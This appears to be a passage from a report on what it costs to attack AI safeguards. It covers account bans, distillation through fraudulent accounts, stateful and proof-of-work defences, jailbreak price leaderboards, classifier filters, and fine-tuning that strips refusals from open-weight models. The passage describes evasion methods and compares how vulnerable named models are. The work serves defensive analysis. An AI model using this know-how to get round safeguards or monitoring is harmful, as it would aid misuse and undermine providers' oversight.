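Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned some of the attacks to use more unflagged queries and fewer flagged ones. For HopSkipJump, avoiding 342 flags took about 1.1 million extra queries, so the redesign saves the attacker money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. For RayS, avoiding 141 flags took only about 60 extra queries, and another version of the attack needed fewer queries of both kinds.

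Few companies publish enough about their enforcement to show how much a flagged query costs an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues used Facebook's rules, which suspended a user's posting rights for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs to be uploaded to an album. From these they estimated that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump would save an attacker money at the upper end of that range but lose money at the lower end.

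They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned one needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. If the detector's owner had banned each account after seven flags, the original attack would have used up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. The company sold access to the detector for checking such images, however, and penalised nobody.

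An attacker who tries only to avoid flags can overspend on ordinary queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts image attacks to minimise the total cost for any given ratio between the price of a flagged query and the price of an ordinary one. A higher penalty for flags therefore changes how attackers search, and their total cost may rise by less than the penalty does.

### What bans could add to a $330 attack

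The fees for attacking a language model can be very low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that an automated attack on two leading classifiers cost $330 and $210 in fees, excluding the months its researchers spent developing it. The attack took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, respectively, on accounts exempt from bans. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, says that so many flagged queries would lead to bans on a range of systems under realistic conditions.

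Suppose half of the 660,000 queries are flagged, the provider bans an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $5. The flag rate, ban threshold and account price are invented. The attacker would draw 330,000 flags and lose 16,500 accounts, so bans would add $82,500 to the $330 in fees.

In general, bans add

Q × f × a / k,

where Q is the number of queries, f the share that draw a flag, a the price of an account and k the number of flags before a ban. In the example each flag costs 25 cents, which is 500 times the fee for a query. Since bans make up over 99% of the total, the estimate is only as good as the invented numbers. If accounts cost ten cents, bans would add $1,650. If they cost $50, bans would add $825,000.

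Bans raise the price of finding an attack but do little to limit how often the attacker can reuse it. The institute's attacks produced universal jailbreaks. If such a jailbreak cost $82,830 to find and worked on 1,000 requests, each request would cost about $83. The full price might deter someone who wanted a single answer but not a group selling access to the jailbreak.

The flags may do more to limit reuse. A provider that sees 330,000 flags has a record of the search and can retrain its classifier, perhaps before the attacker has used the jailbreak many times. Saltzer and Schroeder call this compromise recording. It works even if accounts are free, provided somebody examines the record in time.

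### How many accounts can an attacker get?

Replacing 16,500 accounts is less impractical than it sounds, since companies that copy AI models have used more. They copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

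Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's figures for a campaign that Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with Alibaba. It involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, so the 660,000 queries in the institute's test would equal roughly one day of the campaign. WDEZ reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

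These figures make the number of accounts in the example plausible, at least for an organisation with money and contacts. They don't support the $5 price, because Anthropic doesn't report what the accounts cost. They also come from a different kind of traffic, since individual copying requests usually look like ordinary work and can be recognised only by their volume and repetition. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, whereas an account in the example lasts only 40 queries. A reseller whose accounts kept disappearing after 40 queries would probably raise its price or drop the customer.

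Bans seem unlikely to deter copying just by making it more expensive. At the invented price of $5 per account, the 24,000 accounts in the February report would have cost $120,000, or about three-quarters of a cent per exchange. A company that hopes to save part of the cost of developing a frontier model can easily afford that.

Some attackers don't buy accounts. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The key's owner pays the fees and may be banned, so both prices in the formula fall to the attacker's cost of getting another key.

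A provider can respond by making accounts harder to get or easier to link to each other. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It also linked accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and the timing of requests. If each detected account leads the provider to nine others, the attacker loses ten accounts at a time, and the $82,500 could become as much as $825,000. Tracing also makes attackers more likely to be identified, since Anthropic connected some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

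A company can also leave the accounts open and make the data they collect less useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. If copiers are getting that much less data for the same effort, they would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect what they did before. If part of the drop came from copiers moving to another company's model, the price rose by less.

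### Defences that remember earlier queries

Counting flags on each account works poorly when an attacker has thousands of accounts. A stateful defence judges each query together with earlier ones, and can do so across all users. An unflagged query can then also add to the attacker's costs, if it helps to reveal a pattern. The redesigned HopSkipJump drew 611 flags, but it sends about a million variations of one picture, which would make it much more conspicuous to a stateful defence. Debenedetti and colleagues say that their measure doesn't account for this.

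Researchers first developed these defences for image classifiers. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed flagging users who submitted pictures too similar to their own earlier ones. In 2022, a system called Blacklight compared each new picture with those from all users, so opening more accounts no longer helped attackers. In 2023, Feng and colleagues broke both kinds of defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

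*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing requests is harder with language models. Attackers can reword a request freely, so the defence has to compare meanings. Honest users also send many similar requests, so similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack.

The defence they tested starts with an ordinary classifier that checks each query separately. A second system converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar queries together. When a group reaches five queries, another language model uses a sample to classify whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If it does, the defence blocks the group, including any later queries that fall into it. In tests on 35 harmful requests, the defence cut the success rates of two unmodified automated attacks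 from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time.

An attacker who copies a published tool may therefore fail, while someone with the skill to adapt it succeeds. The attacker then pays partly for expert time instead of queries, and that price could fall again once somebody publishes an adapted tool. Sabolić and colleagues also assumed that the defender had no information about accounts. A provider that combined the grouping with bans and payment records might do better, but they didn't test this. They built the defence from general-purpose models, and a system trained for the job could be stronger.

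### Making users work for each answer

A provider can also require users to do computation for each query. In a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. The usual puzzle is to find a number that, combined with text from the server, produces a hash starting with k zeros in binary. Finding it takes 2^k guesses on average, and the server can check it with one calculation. Each additional zero doubles the user's work, just as each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of guessing the key.

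In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to give harder puzzles to people who were copying an image classifier. Unlike a cipher, the scheme makes honest users solve puzzles too. To estimate how much each answer reveals about the provider's training data, they trained 50 to 250 additional classifiers on that data and compared their answers to each query. The answer reveals more when these classifiers disagree. The server adds up how much each user has learned and makes that user's puzzles harder as the total rises above what an honest user would have learned from the same number of queries.

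The table gives some of their results for handwritten digits and small photographs. Copiers used either the kind of pictures the classifier was built for or pictures of other things.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | – |
| Digits, copier with other pictures | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
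| Digits, copier with similar pictures | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Photographs, honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Photographs, copier with other pictures | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Photographs, copier with similar pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles made copying with other pictures 160 to 290 times slower. But copiers who used similar pictures waited hardly longer than honest users, because their queries were ordinary, and they made the most accurate copies. Companies that distil language models also send prompts that resemble normal work, so a scheme like this might miss them too, although this study did not test it on language models.

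Even the large slowdowns cost little. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour (a round figure for illustration), 6.6 hours of puzzles costs 33 cents. The slowest attack Dziedzic and colleagues tested used 20 million queries built from artificial pictures, and its time rose from under four days to 34 days. At the same rate, 34 days costs about $41, and a copier who rents more cores can finish sooner.

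Attackers can weaken this defense too by using multiple accounts, because the server keeps a separate total for each user. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty from each query alone, so that spreading queries over accounts would not make the puzzles easier, but they leave building and testing this to later work. The puzzles also use energy, and they take longer on a cheap phone than on a well-funded attacker's hardware.

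### What honest users pay

Each of these measures affects honest users. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, the classifier that judged queries one at a time blocked 0.35% of honest queries, and the stateful defence blocked 3.5%. For a service with a million honest queries a day, the number refused would rise from 3,500 to 35,000. Attackers can also raise the share of honest queries blocked on purpose. With only 0.1% of the traffic, they raised it by about five percentage points. A stateful defence may therefore make it easier to harm the provider.

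Honest customers can be banned if false flags accumulate. Suppose again that a provider closes an account after 20 flags, and that a customer sends 50 honest queries a day. At a false-flag rate of 0.35%, the customer would lose the account after about 114 days on average, and at 3.5% after about 11 days. Real errors are probably spread less evenly across customers, so a virologist or a security engineer might reach the limit long before a novelist. A provider can let old flags expire, but this gives patient attackers more flags per account, which raises k in the formula. It can also have a person review each ban, but it must then pay the reviewers.

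Delay matters most for software that makes many calls in a row. The puzzles lengthened honest users' total time by 3% to 23%, depending on the data set. Dziedzic and colleagues had set out to no more than double it. Sabolić and colleagues didn't measure how much delay or storage their stateful defence would add.

The measures also differ in how much a provider must know about its users. Dziedzic and colleagues' server stores one number per person. A stateful defence that covers everyone must keep information about everyone's queries, and in the version described above, a language model reads samples of them together. Some of those samples will contain medical questions or company secrets, and the longer the provider keeps them, the more a thief could steal.

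An honest user has to pass an identity check only once, but an attacker has to pass one for every replacement account. If a check raised the price of a fraudulent account from $5 to $50, it would add $742,500 to the price of the attack in the example. But if a million honest customers each spent five minutes on the same check, they would lose about 83,000 hours in total, and people without suitable documents would lose access. Anthropic's narrower checks spare most customers and fall on students, security researchers and small companies.

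## What does it cost to break the safeguards on today's models?

Bans are only one of the burdens on an attacker, and testers have measured others on commercial models. Some added up their fees, some timed their experts, and others counted the failed attempts for each success. They also defined success differently, so the same model may look easy to break in one test and hard to break in another.

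### A price list from July 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, put a dollar price on breaking the safeguards of four companies' leading models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems in order to test them) had put together by hand.

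The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 harmful requests in each area. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it drew detailed, relevant help on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the testers first tried every attack on eight requests per area and dropped those that worked on fewer than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average price of one by random search |
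|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The price is what the testers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These prices imply that the testers spent about $3,700 on the random search for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker searching this way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

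The same tests give different prices under other definitions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, confirms any promising one on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that passes. This second calculation accounts for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten variations on a single idea than one of ten separate ideas.

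| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Cyber is the cheapest area in which to break Grok 4.5's safeguards by the first measure, but the most expensive apart from biology by the second, possibly because some of the cyber jailbreaks are near-duplicates. Most of these prices would rise five- to elevenfold if the attacker skipped the quick first check and ran the full test on every candidate. FAR.AI's headline comparison, $58 against more than $14,000, combines an average from the first measure with a minimum from the second. By the second measure alone, the strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the area and excluding biology. The ranking is more reliable than any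 single price, because Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The prices for biological jailbreaks may be too high. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, which fits the effort developers have put into that area. But when Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements, it had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the answers to an attack that always worked, that attack would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The comparison included only 60 such answers, though, and a strong attack might produce answers that are easier to recognise. Some expert-built attacks also met the bar, including ten universal biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues don't expect the grader's misses to change how the models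 compare.

### What the fees leave out

Timm and colleagues tested only attacks that were fixed in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's answers, because running them across the whole test would have been too expensive. The February 2026 attack that cost $330 in fees was of this kind. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no price in the first table.

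The largest cost these prices leave out is labour. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else they show only which models are harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to about $195,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If FAR.AI's eleven technical contributors each earned that much and spent a month on the project (both assumptions are for illustration), their labour would have cost about $179,000, or 3,000 times the price of one Grok 4.5 jailbreak. An attacker who obtained the finished tools would avoid nearly all of that cost.

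Experience also reduces the number of candidates an attacker has to test. Random search needed about 16 candidates for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and 56 for each one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 from the red-teamer's list. The published prices cover only the random search, so an expert would probably pay less in fees, but nobody has estimated the cost of the years it takes to become one.

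Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct, and some jailbreaks make a model less competent. Anthropic tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult four-option science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Other jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracts with its own jailbreaks is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

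The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Two jailbreaks that each cost $58 to find could receive very different grades.

### Expert hours

FAR.AI's prices omit labour, which the UK AI Security Institute measured in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and over seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. At a wage of $195,000 for a year of 1,800 working hours, or about $108 an hour, the labour cost rose from $18 to about $760.

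The two times aren't directly comparable, however, because the expert used a publicly known weakness on the first model, while the institute had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. The time for the first model excludes the work of discovering that weakness, so the 40-fold rise compares copying an attack with inventing one. Requiring a new jailbreak is still an improvement for the defender, because many attackers can only copy existing ones. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

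Protection also varies widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Across providers, breaking recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a well-defended area, so an attacker making one of those requests pays only for the query.

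Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort spent on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a public attack competition, differences in general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't rely on greater capability alone to make the next model harder to break.

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The testers' skills and tools improve from one test to the next, so an hour in late 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. If so, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder the second model was to break. Counting hours also leaves out the fees for any automated queries. By late 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and Davies expected attacks to become more complex as defences improved.

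### Two answers for one model

Results from 2026 show that the cost depends heavily on who is looking for the jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. Those six hours come to about $650 in wages. FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 29 June with its 1,500 fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak in any area.

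At least two explanations are possible, and both may be true. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. The safeguards may also have been good at stopping known attacks but weaker against an expert working on that particular model.

FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 also came after a repair. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after dealing with the problem, and FAR.AI ran its tests two weeks later.

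The developers of the two strongest models had already searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. At the rent of two dollars an hour assumed earlier, that is $1.4 million, about a hundred times the minimum price that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. A search that large would probably have found most of the jailbreaks that can be made by combining public building blocks at random, but it may have done less to prepare the model for an approach that nobody had automated.

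### Models released since July

The published results for models released since FAR.AI's test are success rates rather than prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets harmful help. The last column below is calculated from the biological rate.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Attempts per biological success |
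|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 16 |

These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's earlier models. Gray Swan's test counts a success each time a method works, even if it works on only 3% of requests, which falls far short of FAR.AI's 75% bar. The same difference probably explains some of the more alarming headlines. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Rates like these are the relevant measure for an attacker who needs one answer, while the cost of a universal jailbreak is more relevant for one who needs help through a long project.

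Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or once in every 36 messages. Three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (about 330 attempts per success) to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (about nine). These averages cover everyone who took part, so they are a poor guide to what either a beginner or an expert would have to spend.

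The measured cost of an attack can also go out of date without the release of a new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has begun to repeat its tests on models already in use. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady results between early October and early November, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of the questions were close to the boundary of what a model should answer. A change that large could also raise or lower the cost of an attack.

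### What better filters added

Anthropic has published results for several generations of one defence, so we can compare the burden each put on attackers with the burden it put on the defender. The defence, Constitutional Classifiers, uses filters to check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first generation. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four got answers to all eight test questions, but only one did so with a single, fully universal jailbreak. At $108 an hour, that labour would cost about $400,000.

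The filters were expensive for the defender too. They added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to reduce both. They made three changes, one after another:

- One filter now reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. The older system judged them separately, which left gaps that attackers could use.
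- A small filter reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small filter can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal.
- A linear probe replaces the small filter. It multiplies numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer by learned weights, and adds up the results.

The probe takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it passed 5.5% of exchanges on to the larger filter.

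The table compares their version of the older system with the three later ones. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
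|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| With the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older filters added 23% to the computation needed to run a model, the final system adds about 0.8%. Refusals fell by a factor of more than seven compared with the 0.38% in the original paper, but by only about a third compared with the older system in the table. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

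The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems in the trials also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards along the way. The results do support the claim that Anthropic made the filters about 29 times cheaper to run, without any sign of making them easier to break.

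The person who found the one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours, or about $3,250 at the same wage. All the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, or about $188,000. The first figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so someone of average skill for that group should expect a cost closer to the second. A specialist might spend less than either. Leaving out failed attempts matters less for the institute's seven-hour figure, because its team had succeeded against every system it tried.

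Nobody in the final trial found a universal jailbreak for all eight questions. Nobody had found one in the two-stage system's trial either, but experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reward programme measures how hard jailbreaking is for the people it attracts, who may be less skilled than the most capable attackers.

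### When the attacker has the weights

Filters of this kind protect a model only while the developer runs it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model refused every request in a test about evading screening when it had full safeguards, but rarely refused with its biological filters switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

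Someone who downloads a model's weights can drop the filters and retrain the model to remove its other safeguards. Davies's results suggest that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. At that ratio, a jailbreak that takes five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open one.

Breaking some models costs almost nothing, even without retraining. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked unchanged. FAR.AI then used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for its July leaderboard.

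Retraining is cheap because refusing is a small part of what a model has learned. A model learns chemistry, biology and programming from trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it, on far less data, to decline certain requests. This mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the knowledge in place. An attacker who fine-tunes the model, or continues its training on their own data, only has to undo the training to refuse.

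Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations by the counting rule for training. At the GPU speed and rental price assumed earlier, this takes seven minutes and costs 23 cents. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but not prohibitively so. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported removing the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model on a single GPU for less than $200.

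Some companies also sell fine-tuning on closed models. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a summary of FAR.AI's work, reports that fine-tuning can remove their safeguards too. The customer never holds the weights, so the company can inspect the training data and keep its filters running on the fine-tuned model.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much retraining a safeguard survives. Researchers usually report it in steps, where one step means processing a batch of text and adjusting the weights once. Steps alone can mislead, because a batch may hold a few thousand tokens or a few million. The number of tokens is more informative, because researchers can combine it with the model's size to calculate how much computation the retraining takes, and therefore its price.

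Early claims of high resistance didn't hold up well. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented a training method they had tested against up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They broke both with small changes to the fine-tuning, sometimes just by shuffling the data in a different order. The original tests had measured how long the defences lasted against particular fine-tuning setups, and an attacker can switch to another setup with almost no effort.

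In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would have little harmful knowledge for an attacker to uncover. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtering. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

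The attacker then had to teach the model the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers reported that earlier methods applied after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

Fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 35 hours on one GPU, and costs about $69. At the same 30,000 tokens per step, 50 steps would cost about 35 cents. *Deep Ignorance* therefore raised the computing cost of an attack about 200-fold. The increase may be larger, because its models withstood the $69 of fine-tuning. Almost any attacker could still afford $69. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, fine-tuning on the same amount of text would cost about $1,000.

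Computing is probably the smaller part of the effort. The attacker also has to find 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly two or three thousand books' worth, and know enough biology to tell good material from bad. A state laboratory could do that, but a novice who wanted the model because they lacked such knowledge might not know where to begin.

An attacker can also get around filtering without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't already have the right documents. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls such results early evidence and says it is unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering in practice. Filtering may suit biology and chemistry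 better than hacking, because a model that never read about software flaws would also be worse at fixing them. Developers have to decide what to filter before training begins, since filtering the data afterwards would mean training the model again.

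## What do real attackers spend, and what do they do instead?

The price of an attack is a poor guide to how often anyone will pay it. Researchers who estimate the price of jailbreaks set out to break a particular model, but a criminal usually wants money or a company's files, and attacks a model only if that is the easiest way to get them.

### Old tricks against classifiers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods academics study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about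 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that people had known for decades, but no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

The 9,000 pages were only those near the detector's decision threshold. An attacker who stops as soon as the verdict changes would produce a page near that threshold. A more thorough attacker could produce a page that the detector confidently passed as safe, and nobody would have sent it to the experts.

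A second case was Facebook's spam detector. A spammer has to get past all four of its layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as those that need many queries, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning helps most in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict also takes time to arrive, so the spammer may not know which action caused it, or that a model was involved.

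The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on knowing how phishing works. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per query, the third-place team's extra 288 queries would cost 29 cents, which an expert paid $108 an hour (the rate used earlier) earns in about ten seconds. A criminal would probably have preferred the faster method.

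Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from the top security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 about attacks on machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted expenses but not people's time. That time may be the main cost. The head of AI at the security company Sophos told researchers that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with nothing recognisable in common, rather than computing an adversarial example.

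Apruzzese and colleagues argued that a defence has value even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. Carlini and colleagues had told testers to assume an infinitely thorough adversary. The two recommendations are compatible if the first is about which defences to deploy and the second is about testing what a defence can withstand.

### What outsiders can reach

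Academics have also assumed that attackers have more access than real systems usually give them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems for companies. Only 4.1% reported a system where an outsider had both the model and the ability to feed it inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% for systems where an outsider could feed the model inputs, whether or not they had the model itself.

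Survey respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks need to make a model give a wrong answer (evasion) or to copy it.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Evasion attacks that need this many | Copying attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
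| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that access in practice is mostly all or nothing, while researchers concentrate on cases in between. They are right about the limits, but their conclusion makes the attacks look less practical than they are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit. About 24% of the practitioners allow more than 1,000 queries, which is over half of the 44% who allow any queries at all. Ten of the eleven evasion attacks would fit within those limits.

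The answers are self-reported and date from mid-2023. The researchers also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey covers companies' own models. A public chatbot accepts queries from anyone who signs up, so in that respect it belongs in the bottom row.

### When the gradient is the easy way

Later work on classifiers has mostly confirmed the 2022 finding. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied systems that watch a network for intruders. They still describe an attacker with access to the model's gradients as highly unrealistic, because outsiders can neither see nor query these systems.

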